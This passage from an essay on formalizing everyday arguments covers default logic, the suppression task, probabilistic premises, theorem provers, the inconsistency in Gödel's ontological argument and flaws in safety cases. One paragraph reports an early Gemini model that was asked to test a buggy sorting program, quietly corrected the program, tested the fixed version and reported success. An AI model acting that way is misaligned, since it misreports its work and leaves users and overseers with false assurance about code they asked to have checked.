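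A simpler option would be to assert only that if p should not promise to live with q for life, then p should not marry q. Wehr's method allows such specific axioms, and this one has no consequences for blood donors. But the proof would then no longer require the premise that marrying involves a promise, which was Walton's reason for connecting the two acts. The new axiom connects them without giving a reason, much like the associated conditional.

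## Conclusions that new information can overturn

Adding premises to a valid argument cannot make it invalid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Suppose the resident's premises are ∀x(S(x) → C(x)) and S(m), and a neighbour adds that ambulances need Mill Street to reach the hospital. C(m) still follows, because any interpretation that makes all three premises true also makes the first two true, and therefore C(m). The same four-line proof also still works with the extra premise.

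This holds even if the new premise contradicts the old ones. If the neighbour adds ¬C(m), no interpretation makes all the premises true, so every conclusion follows, including C(m) and ¬C(m). C(m) stops following only if a premise is removed.

Monotonicity suits mathematics because mathematicians don't have to recheck a theorem each time they prove another. But many everyday inferences are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls defeasible, meaning that the reasoner draws the conclusion tentatively and may retract it given further information. One kind is induction, such as predicting snow in Calgary this winter because it has snowed there every winter so far. Another is inference to the best explanation, such as the police theory that Leighton Hay had cut his hair overnight, which forensic tests on the clippings later undermined.

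### Birds that do not fly

In the standard example, you believe that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, so you conclude that Tweety flies. Then you learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, so you withdraw the conclusion, but you still believe that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

First-order logic cannot represent this if "birds fly" becomes ∀x(Bird(x) → Flies(x)). When the author adds that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the premises contradict each other, and a theorem prover can derive anything at all from them. The obvious repair is to write the exception into the premise:

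∀x((Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x)) → Flies(x))

The rule that all birds except penguins fly is still false, because ostriches, newly hatched chicks and birds with broken wings don't fly either. Using the rule to conclude that Tweety flies also requires the premise that Tweety is not a penguin, and someone who has heard only that Tweety is a bird has no grounds to assert that. Every further exception written into the rule adds another such premise.

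There is no end to the exceptions. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, consider the sentence "If it was raining, Alicia got wet." She could have stayed dry because she had an umbrella or a raincoat, or because she was indoors, under a tree or under an awning. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the qualification problem. An author can try to cover all the exceptions with a single predicate:

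∀x((Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x)) → Flies(x))

But the author then has to assert that Tweety is not abnormal, and explain "abnormal" in the guide. If the guide explains it as "unable to fly for whatever reason", the new premise assumes that Tweety can fly. If the guide lists reasons instead, the list will be incomplete.

Replacing "all" with "most" doesn't work either. Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false even though most Canadians are right-handed, while "ducks lay eggs" is true even though only some ducks do. They tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of reasoning with such sentences. Several did well, but most either read the sentences as having no exceptions or failed to distinguish a reasonable inference from a valid one. Those models are now well behind the best, but a person translating an argument can easily make the same mistake. "The city should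 close streets that run past schools" has the same form as "birds fly", and the resident may not have meant "every street".

### The library experiment

*Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, by the psychologist Ruth Byrne (1989), showed how easily people take back a simple valid inference. One group of participants read that a student would study late in the library if she had an essay to finish, and that she had one. A second group read an extra premise, that she would study late there if she had a textbook to read. For a third group, the extra premise was instead "If the library stays open, then she will study late in the library."

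Participants had to assume that the premises were true and choose what necessarily followed. The options were that she will study late in the library, that she will not, and that she may or may not. In the first two groups, 96% chose the first option, which follows by modus ponens. In the third group, only 38% did, although the argument still contained both original premises.

Byrne also tried three other facts in place of "She has an essay to finish." Dietz Saldanha and Kakas (2020), in *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task*, list all twelve results:

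| Fact given, and conclusion drawn | Essay premise only | Textbook premise added | Open-library premise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has an essay, so she will study late | 96% | 96% | 38% |
| She will not study late, so she has no essay | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| She has no essay, so she will not study late | 46% | 4% | 63% |
| She will study late, so she has an essay | 71% | 13% | 54% |

Only the inferences in the top two rows are valid. The textbook premise hardly affected these, but it almost eliminated the invalid ones, presumably because it reminded people that she might study for some other reason. The open-library premise greatly reduced both valid inferences. The two added premises have the same logical form, so participants must have been using what they knew about libraries and textbooks.

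Other researchers have found the same effect, usually a smaller one. Neth and Beller (1999), in *How Knowledge Interferes with Reasoning*, gave 50 volunteers problems based on fifteen situations. Acceptance of modus ponens fell from 92.7% to 64.0% when they added a further requirement, and stayed at 92.7% when they added an alternative condition like the textbook. Cariani and Rips pooled earlier studies and found that about half of participants typically accept modus ponens after reading a further requirement. In their own first experiment, with 31 students, acceptance fell from 99% to 35% when they added "If Alicia remembered her umbrella, Alicia did not get wet." In a second, with 16 students, adding only that Alicia *might* have remembered her umbrella lowered acceptance from 92% to 56%. These samples are small, but the effect is large and has appeared in many studies.

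### Why people take the conclusion back

Byrne's explanation, restated in *Inference and Imagination*, is that people reason by imagining possibilities. The open-library premise makes them think of a counterexample in which a student has an essay to finish but the library is locked. They may then merge the two conditionals into "if she has an essay and the library stays open, she will study late". However, *The suppression of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning* (Bonnefon and Hilton, 2002) cites a study in which only a minority of participants merged the premises. More often, participants drew the conclusion first and then amended it.

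Bonnefon and Hilton explain the effect by the norms of conversation. Speakers have little reason to mention that the library has to be open unless it might be closed, so people take the premise as a hint that it might be. If so, removing the hint should restore the inference, as Rosemary Stevenson and David Over had already found in one case. Their participants read that John will have a fish supper if he goes fishing, that he will have one if he catches a fish, and that he goes fishing. When they also read that John is always lucky when he goes fishing, they no longer hesitated to conclude that he will have a fish supper. Bonnefon and Hilton also predicted less doubt if the requirement was worded as a weaker hint, such as "If she studies late at the library, then the library stays open late," and their results supported this.

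Stevenson and Over proposed that people judge how probable the conclusion is, and that the added premise makes them doubt the first premise. Cariani and Rips object that people accept modus ponens even when its first premise is absurd. Some participants are told that if a car runs into a brick wall, it will speed up, and that the car runs into a brick wall. They conclude that it will speed up as readily as participants given the sensible version conclude that it will stop. So people can assume a premise for the sake of argument when nothing in the problem calls it into question.

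Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen think people understand an ordinary conditional as "if A, and nothing abnormal is the case, then B". The open-library premise then draws attention to one abnormality. Cariani and Rips instead think that a conditional covers only the possibilities under consideration, and that the added premise brings in new ones. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas describe the same process as a contest between two arguments, and neither defeats the other. One argument is for studying late, and the other is based on the possibility that the library is closed.

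It is tempting to conclude that people do not use monotonic logic. But Cariani and Rips also found that the students who would not conclude that Alicia got wet were mostly willing to conclude that she remembered her umbrella or got wet. Acceptance of this weaker conclusion was 91%. Suppose that the umbrella sentence had led them to understand the first premise as:

(Rain ∧ ¬Umbrella) → Wet

In first-order logic, this and Rain entail "Umbrella or Wet" but not "Wet", which matches most students' answers. In another of Byrne's experiments, participants also learned that the further requirement was met, and all of them accepted the conclusion. These results are compatible with people making ordinary deductions from a premise they have qualified without saying so. But the qualification may not occur to anyone, including the speaker, until something brings it to mind, and by then the author may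 already have written the formula.

### Default logic

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic in which a conclusion can disappear when new facts arrive. It adds default rules to first-order logic. A default rule has three parts, written A : B / C, and permits the conclusion C if A has a proof and B is consistent with everything else one accepts. The rule for birds is:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

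Suppose the facts are that Tweety (t) is a bird and that no penguin flies. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Bird(t) is one of the facts, so the first part of the rule is satisfied.
2. ¬Flies(t) does not follow from the facts, so it is consistent to suppose that Tweety flies.
3. The rule therefore permits the conclusion Flies(t).

If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, ¬Flies(t) follows by ordinary logic, so step 2 fails and the rule no longer applies. The author does not have to withdraw anything or list the exceptions in advance.

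When there are several default rules, applying one can block another, so the conclusions may depend on the order in which the rules are applied. To handle this, Reiter defined a test that begins with a guess at the complete set of conclusions, E. One then starts again from the facts and adds everything that follows from them, using ordinary logic and every default rule whose first part has been proved and whose second part E does not contradict. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension, a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold given the facts and the rules.

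The facts about Mill Street are that it runs past a school, S(m), and that ambulances need it, A(m). Let the default rules be that the city should close streets that run past schools and should not close streets that ambulances need:

- S(x) : C(x) / C(x)
- A(x) : ¬C(x) / ¬C(x)

There are three guesses to test:

- *The city should close Mill Street.* The first rule applies and produces C(m). The second is blocked, because the guess contains C(m). The result is the set we guessed, so it is an extension.
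- *The city should not close Mill Street.* Now the second rule applies and the first is blocked, so this is also an extension.
- *Neither conclusion.* The guess blocks neither rule, so both apply and produce C(m) and ¬C(m). This is not the set we guessed, so it is not an extension.

The same facts and rules can support two incompatible sets of conclusions, called extensions. The textbook example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, one extension includes the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist and the other includes the conclusion that he was not.

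A cautious reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, and can still reach some conclusions this way. In another version that Kirkpatrick and Sterken use, Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and doves and hawks are both politically active, so Nixon is politically active either way. But a cautious reasoner reaches no conclusion about whether to close Mill Street.

The alternative is to rank the rules. If "penguins don't fly" were a default rule too, the Tweety example would also have two extensions, but most people would say that the rule about penguins should take priority because it is more specific. Neither the rule about streets past schools nor the rule about streets that ambulances need is more specific than the other, so someone has to decide which consideration matters more, and the residents disagree about that.

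Default rules fit some legal reasoning well. Antoniou, a computer scientist, represents the presumption of innocence as a rule for concluding that an accused person is innocent if nothing known contradicts this. Another of his examples comes from German law, under which the state usually expels a foreigner who has committed a crime, but not a political refugee. "Usually" becomes a default rule, and the exception becomes an ordinary premise that blocks the rule for political refugees. Lawmakers can add exceptions later without rewriting the rule.

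Another remedy, circumscription, is to assume that a generalization has as few exceptions as possible. In an example from the Encyclopedia.com article *Non-Monotonic Logic*, one would conclude that bats, being mammals, don't fly, until one learns that they are exceptional mammals.

These logics are harder for machines to use. To apply a default rule, a program must establish that something does *not* follow from the facts, and the results of Church and Turing imply that no program can do this in every case. Finished arguments are also harder to check. Anyone can check the last line of the Mill Street proof by looking at two earlier lines, but to check a default step they would have to consider every fact the author accepts. This is a serious drawback for Wehr, who wants critics to be able to judge each part of an argument separately. He also worries that authors would use defeasible steps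 to avoid making their arguments valid.

### Ten premises at 95%

If authors keep to first-order logic, they have to put the uncertainty in the premises. The simplest way is to ask how probable each premise is.

When the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. So the conclusion is no more likely to be false than it is that at least one premise is false, and that probability is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. With premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C:

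1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ))

If an argument has ten premises, each 95% probable, their chances of being false add up to 10 × 5% = 50%, so validity guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% probable. The probability is that low only if no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. If the premises are independent, all ten are true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The conclusion is then at least 60% probable, and perhaps more, since it could be true even if a premise is false. To guarantee that the conclusion is at least 95% probable, ten premises must average 99.5%. With twenty premises at 95%, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

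The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an extreme case. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, which seems high enough to justify believing that it will lose. But if you believe this of every ticket, your beliefs entail that no ticket will win, which you know is false. The thousand uncertainties of 0.1% add up to 100%, so the inequality gives no support to the conclusion that no ticket will win.

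David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, shows that the problem also arises outside gambling. An author believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. This seems sensible and even modest, although her beliefs cannot all be true. If the book makes 200 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 13%.

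Readers of an interpreted formal proof can be in the same position. Wehr asks them to accept or reject each axiom without considering the others. A reader who finds each of ten axioms 95% probable might accept them all and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. None of Wehr's five kinds of criticism quite fits this doubt, since the reader cannot name an axiom that is probably false. The reader could reject every axiom that is less than certain, but few factual axioms would remain.

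Wehr's own examples suggest that it is better to put the probabilities inside the axioms. "Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing" is certainly true, and a thousand premises like it do not entail that every ticket will lose. His argument about the hair in the newspaper works this way.

### Conclusions that depend on the evidence considered

Thomas Gordon complained in 1988 that monotonic logic supplies only endless statements of the form "this would be true if that is true", which are little help to someone who has to decide without knowing whether "that" is true. Wehr replies that this confuses the logic with the theories people can write in it. First-order logic has no built-in rule for when to presume something or prefer one belief to another, but an author can state such a rule as a premise. Conditionals are just as useful when they are about probabilities or laws with exceptions.

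Wehr handles inference to the best explanation by formalizing the competing theories, defining what makes one better than another, and proving that one is better by that definition. A further premise is that being better to this degree justifies a practical conclusion, such as abandoning a scientific theory or finding someone guilty. Later evidence doesn't invalidate the proof, but it may give people a reason to reject that premise. Wehr acknowledges that a comparison can be reasonable given the evidence it uses and still leave out evidence that matters.

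He deals with conflicting considerations in a similar way. In his argument about Sue Rodriguez, who wanted a doctor's help to end her life, he concludes only that four concerns do not justify ruling against her. Someone could later show that those four and a fifth together do justify it, without contradicting his argument. He compares this to asking whether most members of a set have some property. The answer could be no for a small part of the set, yes for a larger part and no again for one larger still.

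This is a good way to avoid overstating an argument's scope. But the court had to decide whether to grant the request, not whether four concerns were enough to refuse it. To reach that decision from a conclusion about the four concerns, the court needs a premise such as "no other concern matters enough to change the result", which new information can overturn.

Arguments that offer several independent reasons cause a different problem. Suppose that the prosecution in a murder trial relies on three claims:

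- R₁: The murder weapon belonged to the suspect.
- R₂: An eyewitness correctly saw the suspect running from the scene.
- R₃: The suspect's blood was ten feet from the victim.

Wehr considers adding the simplifying assumption (R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ R₃) → G, where G means that the suspect is guilty. The argument is then valid, but it fails if the defence refutes any one of the three claims. In ordinary reasoning, losing the eyewitness would weaken the case without destroying it. Wehr agrees that the formula does not capture what people usually mean when they give several reasons, although both sides might accept it for tactical reasons. The prosecution would have to prove only the three claims, and the defence would have to refute only the weakest. But the defence would be conceding that the three claims together establish guilt, when all three could be true of an innocent person. For example, an associate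 might have borrowed the suspect's gun, killed the victim, and injured the suspect when he tried to intervene.

Programs such as Carneades, which lets users weigh reasons for and against a claim, are designed for arguments of this kind. Wehr thinks that simply listing reasons suits only fast, speculative reasoning, because a critic can refute one reason after another without being able to say that the argument has failed. When there is time, he wants the author to explain how much each reason contributes.

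Probability theory can do this. Suppose the odds of guilt before any of this evidence were 1 to 100, and each of the three pieces of evidence is ten times as likely to turn up if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. If the three pieces are otherwise independent, the odds become 1/100 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Without the eyewitness, the probability is 50%. People may disagree about these numbers, but they can see how much losing a witness would change the probability of guilt.

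The probability of guilt *given these three pieces of evidence* is still 91% after a fourth is discovered, but the court now needs the probability given all four. So monotonic logic can represent a change of mind, as long as the author adds a premise that the argument has used all the relevant evidence available. A theorem prover cannot check whether that premise is still true.

### Trusting an expert

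Walton, who constructed the argument against marriage, thinks deductive logic is unsuited to arguments from expert opinion. In a passage Wehr quotes, he says a deductive version would depend on the rule that whatever an expert says is true. Because experts make mistakes, he prefers to treat an expert's opinion as a defeasible reason and test it with critical questions, such as whether the subject is within the expert's field and whether other experts agree.

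Wehr answers that nobody needs the universal rule. He imagines a trial in which John Doe is accused of killing someone with his car. A forensics expert who examined the skid marks and the tyres testifies that she is certain the car was going at least 75 miles per hour just before it began to skid. Let Y mean that she gave this testimony, and X that the car was going at least that fast. The prosecutor can use two premises, Y and Y → X. The second is about one statement by one expert, so it can be true even if other experts are often wrong.

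Taken alone, Y → X is the associated conditional again. Jurors who heard the testimony but doubt that Doe was speeding will doubt the conditional just as much. Wehr thinks the argument is strong because the prosecutor is prepared to replace the two premises with a longer proof. Its premises would include the length of the skid marks, the weight of the car, the wind resistance, and an upper limit on the friction between the tyres and the road. The defence could check the measurements against photographs of the scene and challenge the physics step by step.

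In his second example, he imagines that experts on the United Nations' climate panel state their most confident ten-year predictions precisely enough for outsiders to check, and that their governments sign a contract giving oil-producing countries valuable rights to pollute if the predictions fail. The premise "the experts say this" then becomes "the experts say this and clearly believe it", since they and their governments would have a lot to lose. The contract makes it easier to trust that the experts are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

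Wehr has answered Walton's objection as stated, because a deductive argument from expert opinion does not have to assume that experts are infallible. It is less clear that he has shown how to do without trust. The longer proof about the skid marks is hardly an argument from expert opinion, since it is based on physics and measurements that anyone could in principle check. But most jurors don't know how much friction there is between a tyre and a road, and will accept that premise because the expert vouches for it.

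Some experts cannot supply a longer proof. An experienced doctor may recognize a rare disease at a glance without being able to say how. The best available premises might be that she is right in 95% of such cases and that nothing is unusual about this one. The second premise has the same problem as the premise that Tweety is not abnormal.

Wehr also makes a more ambitious claim, that any really solid use of a defeasible pattern can become a really solid deductive argument, "with enough effort and perhaps a little creativity". He supports it with these two invented examples of expert opinion and with his longer arguments. The claim is hard to test because, if someone fails to convert a particular argument, Wehr can always say that the argument was not solid or that they should have tried harder.

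Suppose a witness now reports oil on the road where Doe's car skidded. With a default rule such as "if an expert testifies to something, accept it unless there is evidence against it", the court keeps the rule and drops the conclusion. In Wehr's version, the argument remains valid but might not be sound, because the premise about friction may be false. Either way, the court becomes less confident that Doe was speeding. But in Wehr's version the premise about friction was stated from the beginning, so the defence could have had the road inspected before the witness came forward.

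That advantage is worth a lot of work in a murder or manslaughter case, but much less in most situations where people rely on defeasible reasoning. In *Deductive Reasoning*, Evans gives the example of telling someone that if they catch the 8.00 train, they will get to work on time. The train might break down, but the advice is still good, and listing everything that could go wrong on the way would help nobody.

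## What a theorem prover's verdict means

A theorem prover takes premises and a conclusion, written as formulas, and searches for a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), the search ends when the program finds a proof, detects that there is none, or runs out of resources such as time. People often run a second program alongside the prover to search for a counterexample interpretation. An author can therefore get one of three results: a proof, a counterexample, or no answer.

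In *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) run both programs on Georg Cantor's theorem that if a rule assigns a subset of a collection to each member of the collection, some subset is not assigned to any member. The counterexample finder found no counterexample, and two provers found a proof. Benzmüller and Scott then replaced the collection of subsets with any other collection, which makes the statement false. The finder returned a counterexample with two one-member collections and a rule that assigns the member of one to the member of the other.

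### A proof by refutation

Many provers work by refutation. They add the negation of the conclusion to the premises and try to derive a contradiction. If they succeed, no interpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the argument is valid.

Suppose the resident argues: "Every pupil walks or cycles to school. Those who walk use Mill Street, and those who cycle use it too. So every pupil uses Mill Street." Let the domain be the pupils, and let W(x) mean that x walks, B(x) that x cycles, and U(x) that x uses Mill Street.

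The prover first rewrites the formulas so that they contain only "or" and "not". "If x walks, x uses Mill Street" becomes ¬W(x) ∨ U(x), which is true in the same cases. The prover also drops the universal quantifiers, since each remaining x stands for any pupil. The negated conclusion is that some pupil does not use Mill Street, so the prover gives this pupil a new name, a.

After that, the prover needs only one rule, resolution, which derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. When one line is about any x and the other is about a, the prover substitutes a for x.

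1. W(x) ∨ B(x), a premise
2. ¬W(x) ∨ U(x), a premise
3. ¬B(x) ∨ U(x), a premise
4. ¬U(a), the negated conclusion
5. ¬W(a), from lines 2 and 4
6. B(a), from lines 1 and 5
7. U(a), from lines 3 and 6
8. Contradiction, from lines 4 and 7

In words, this pupil does not use Mill Street, so does not walk, so must cycle, and so does use Mill Street.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ways of searching for a contradiction, starting from four lines of the same form. A program that combines every possible pair of lines needs 21 lines and derives one of them six times, while a program that always works from its latest line needs eight. The difference matters because research problems can require hundreds of thousands of steps.

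### Searches that never end

Every valid argument has a proof, which is a finite string of symbols. A program could therefore check every possible string in order of length and eventually find the proof. Resolution is also guaranteed to find a proof if the argument is valid, and it is much faster.

If the argument is invalid, the search for a proof may go on forever, and the program can't always tell whether another hour would help. The counterexample finder can try every interpretation with one thing in the domain, then every interpretation with two things, and so on. This often succeeds quickly, but some invalid arguments have only infinite counterexamples:

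- Every street is shorter than some street.
- If x is shorter than y, and y is shorter than z, then x is shorter than z.
- So some street is shorter than itself.

In a finite city, anyone who keeps moving from a street to a longer one must eventually return to a street they have already visited. By the second premise, that street is shorter than itself. So the conclusion is true in every finite interpretation that makes the premises true. But if the domain is the whole numbers and "shorter than" means "less than", the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

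No program can determine, for every first-order argument, whether it is valid. This is Church's theorem. Turing's proof uses the fact that first-order premises can describe each step of a computer program. If the conclusion is "the program eventually stops", the argument is valid exactly when the program does stop. A perfect test for validity would therefore predict whether any program stops. No test can do that, because somebody could write a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

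This hardly matters for the original Mill Street argument, which has only one-place predicates. Streets that satisfy the same predicates are interchangeable, so with two predicates, S and C, there are at most four kinds of street. If the argument had a counterexample, it would have one with four streets. A program can therefore decide whether the argument is valid by checking all 1,024 interpretations with four streets (16 possible extensions for S, times 16 for C, times four streets that m could name).

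Predicates that relate two things, such as "hates the traffic on", remove this guarantee, though a modern prover will probably still settle a short argument. Long lists of premises cause more trouble in practice, as Wehr and the developers of Cyc found. When a prover returns no answer, the author still doesn't know whether the argument is valid and should try again with fewer premises or more time.

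Somebody asked on a philosophy website whether a computer could scan Plato's *Republic* and list its mistakes in reasoning. The philosopher Alexander George (2008) replied that this was not going to happen. His reasons included Church's theorem and philosophers' disagreement about the laws of logic. He also pointed out that checking the logic is only a small part of evaluating an argument, because somebody has to judge the assumptions too. This last reason is by far the most important for everyday arguments.

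### Contradictory premises

Contradictory premises prove anything, and refutation makes it easy to see why, because the prover can find its contradiction in the premises alone. Suppose an author assumes that the city should close every street that runs past a school, that it should not close any street that ambulances need, and that Mill Street runs past a school and is needed by ambulances. The prover will then confirm that the city should close Mill Street, but it will also confirm any unrelated conclusion, such as that the city should sell the library.

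Authors can check for inconsistent premises by using the counterexample finder to search for an interpretation that makes all the premises true. If it finds one, the premises are consistent. Authors can also check whether the proof used the negated conclusion. If it did not, the contradiction came from the premises alone.

Sometimes a contradiction comes from a bug in the software. *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* (Dougherty and von Hippel, 2026) reports that the developers of Agda, a proof language, keep a special label for bugs that let users prove a falsehood. In January 2026 the label covered 74 closed reports and nine open ones.

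A prover found contradictory premises in an argument by Kurt Gödel, one of the most important logicians of the twentieth century. In a manuscript of 1970, Gödel tried to prove that there is a God-like being, which he defined as one that has every "positive" property. His axioms included these:

- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the other property is positive too.
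- Necessary existence is positive.

He defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Nothing could be different from itself. The property of being different from itself therefore necessarily implies every property, because there could never be a thing that had the first property and lacked the second.
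2. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is an essence of everything.
3. So a thing has necessary existence only if there must be something that is different from itself. Since there can't be, nothing could have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is therefore an impossible property as well, and it implies every property, just as in step 1. Since it is positive, every property is positive. But by the first axiom, a property and its negation cannot both be positive.

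Gödel had shown his notes to the logician Dana Scott, who discussed a slightly different version in a seminar. In Scott's version, an essence of a thing must also be a property that the thing has. This blocks step 2. When Benzmüller and Scott added the same clause to Gödel's definition, the counterexample finder returned an interpretation that makes the axioms true. It has one possible world containing one being, which is God-like. This shows that the axioms are consistent, but gives no reason to believe them.

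The prover, Leo-II, uses a higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2016) recount in *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument* that it found the contradiction in 2013, some forty years after the manuscript became known. They then spent a long time working out what the proof meant. The philosopher Robert Adams had come close to finding the contradiction. He remarked that an impossible property would count as an essence and that this had undesirable consequences, but did not say that the axioms were inconsistent.

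The mathematician Timothy Chow later called the problem "a minor, fixable bug". Benzmüller replied in *Odifreddi* (2022), a mailing-list message, that as far as he knew nobody had found it before Leo-II. Both points are fair. Adding one clause, which appears in Gödel's own earlier notes, repairs the argument, but expert readers had missed the contradiction for decades.

Provers have also confirmed that Scott's version is valid, and that its axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true. Critics of the argument already knew about this consequence, and many people would sooner give up an axiom than accept it. C. A. Anderson and Petr Hájek proposed new axioms to avoid it, then disagreed about Hájek's claim that two of Anderson's axioms followed from the rest. Anderson and a co-author replied that this was true only if the same individuals exist in every possible world, and Hájek apparently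 accepted this. In *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo ran provers with and without that assumption and found that Hájek's original claim held either way.

They suggest applying their approach to law, politics and ethics. But Gödel, Anderson and Hájek had already written their arguments in symbols, and Anderson and Hájek disagreed about what followed from the axioms. The residents of Mill Street haven't written their arguments in symbols, and they disagree about whether the premises are true.

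### Begging the question

The argument "P, therefore P" is valid, because no interpretation makes P both true and false. But it begs the question, since anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise. In a letter to a newspaper, the repetition is usually less obvious, as in "The city should close Mill Street to cars, because it would be wrong to let cars go on using it."

A program could easily reject arguments whose conclusion is an exact copy of a premise. It could not go much further, because whether an argument begs the question depends on why people accept its premises. For example, "The council must close Mill Street and Church Lane, so it must close Mill Street" translates into the same formulas whoever says it. It is a good argument from someone who has just read a court order that names both streets, but useless from someone who believes the premise only because they already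 believed each street must close.

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) cites a textbook that lists eight formal fallacies, which are flaws identifiable from an argument's form alone. Two of them are begging the question and having incompatible premises. An argument with either flaw is valid, so a program that tests only for validity will accept it.

### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose a council promises that there will be no traffic accidents on closed streets, and its guide defines a closed street as one that no vehicle ever enters. With a few obvious premises, a theorem prover could confirm the promise. But if buses and ambulances may use every street in the council's plan, none of those streets is closed in this sense. The proof therefore doesn't show that those streets will be free of traffic accidents, which is what the residents thought the council had promised.

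Dougherty and von Hippel warn that such mistakes are very common in proofs about software, where a badly defined concept can accidentally make the proof trivial. They also describe asking an early version of Gemini, Google's language model, to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate error. Gemini corrected the program while writing the tests, ran them on the corrected version, and reported success.

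Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends that a machine check the proof while a person checks the statement being proved. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long, but the theorem is short. If Lean has checked the proof, a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches Fermat's. Miranda admits that this is not trivial, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is "worse than no proof at all", but checking the statement is far less work than checking the whole proof.

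Miranda wants to extend this division of labour well beyond mathematics, and sees no reason in principle why even love can't be formalized. However, dividing the labour this way saves work only when the proof is much longer than the statements a person has to check. Two of the Mill Street proof's four lines are premises, so a person who has checked the premises and the guide has done nearly all the work and hardly needs a machine. Wehr's argument about the hair in the newspaper is a better candidate for machine checking because the calculation is long, though readers still have to judge his assumptions about beard hair.

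Checking what a statement means is hard even in mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that much of a mathematician's most important work is finding good definitions. They quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who thought that mathematicians worry more about not knowing what an author means than about not being sure that the author is right.

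### Learning from a counterexample

A counterexample interpretation shows that an argument is invalid as formalized. The original may still be a good argument, because it is defeasible, because it leaves out an obvious premise, or because the formalization lost something. The counterexample itself can help an author tell these cases apart:

- "Every fox is cute, so all vixens are cute." The counterexample contains a vixen that is not a fox, so only an obvious premise is missing.
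- "It has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, so it will snow there this winter." The counterexample contains a winter without snow, which is possible but unlikely, so the argument is reasonable but defeasible.
- "Mill Street runs past a school, so the city should close it to cars." The counterexample contains a street that runs past a school and that the city should leave open. Many residents believe there are such streets, so the missing premise is controversial.

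The program returns the same kind of result for all three, and a person has to decide what it means.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) developed a method, computational hermeneutics, that treats formalizing an argument and assessing it as a single task. An author tries a formalization, runs the programs, revises the formulas in response, and runs them again. For the resident, this might go as follows:

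1. She enters S(m) as the premise and C(m) as the conclusion. The finder returns a street that runs past a school and that the city should leave open.
2. She adds ∀x(S(x) → C(x)), and the prover finds a proof.
3. She also thinks that the city should not close the High Street, h, which runs past a school and carries all the buses. When she adds S(h) and ¬C(h), the prover finds that her premises contradict each other.
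4. She limits the general premise to streets without buses: ∀x((S(x) ∧ ¬Bus(x)) → C(x)). Her premises are now consistent, but the finder returns an interpretation in which Mill Street carries buses.
5. She adds ¬Bus(m). The prover finds a proof, and the finder confirms that the premises are consistent.

She now has a more careful view than the one in her letter. She could have reached it by talking to a sceptical neighbour, but the program is quick, and a neighbour might have been too polite to point out a gap in her argument.

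In *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller apply the method to another argument for the existence of God, by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. They argue that computers can help people understand arguments as well as verify them. A later paper, *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020), also formalizes which arguments in a debate support or attack others. This provides a further test of a formalization, since a good formalization of an objection should conflict with the argument it was meant to rebut.

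If the resident keeps revising her formulas until the prover finds a proof, the final proof is not evidence that her original reasoning was valid. She could have stopped at the second run by adding the associated conditional, S(m) → C(m), but she would have learned nothing. The method helps her only if she asks at each step whether she believes the new premise.

### Flaws in real safety arguments

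Engineers often have to write a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system such as a nuclear plant is safe enough to use. Safety cases are a good test of formal checking because they are long, mistakes can be fatal, and engineers have time to get them right. If the usual mistakes are invalid steps, a prover could find them.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two reviewers independently look for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. One was for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, one for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and one for managing European airspace as a single system. The reviewers found 45 flaws:

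| Flaw | Aircraft spacing | Radioactive waste | Single airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Omitting key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Generalizing from too few cases | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
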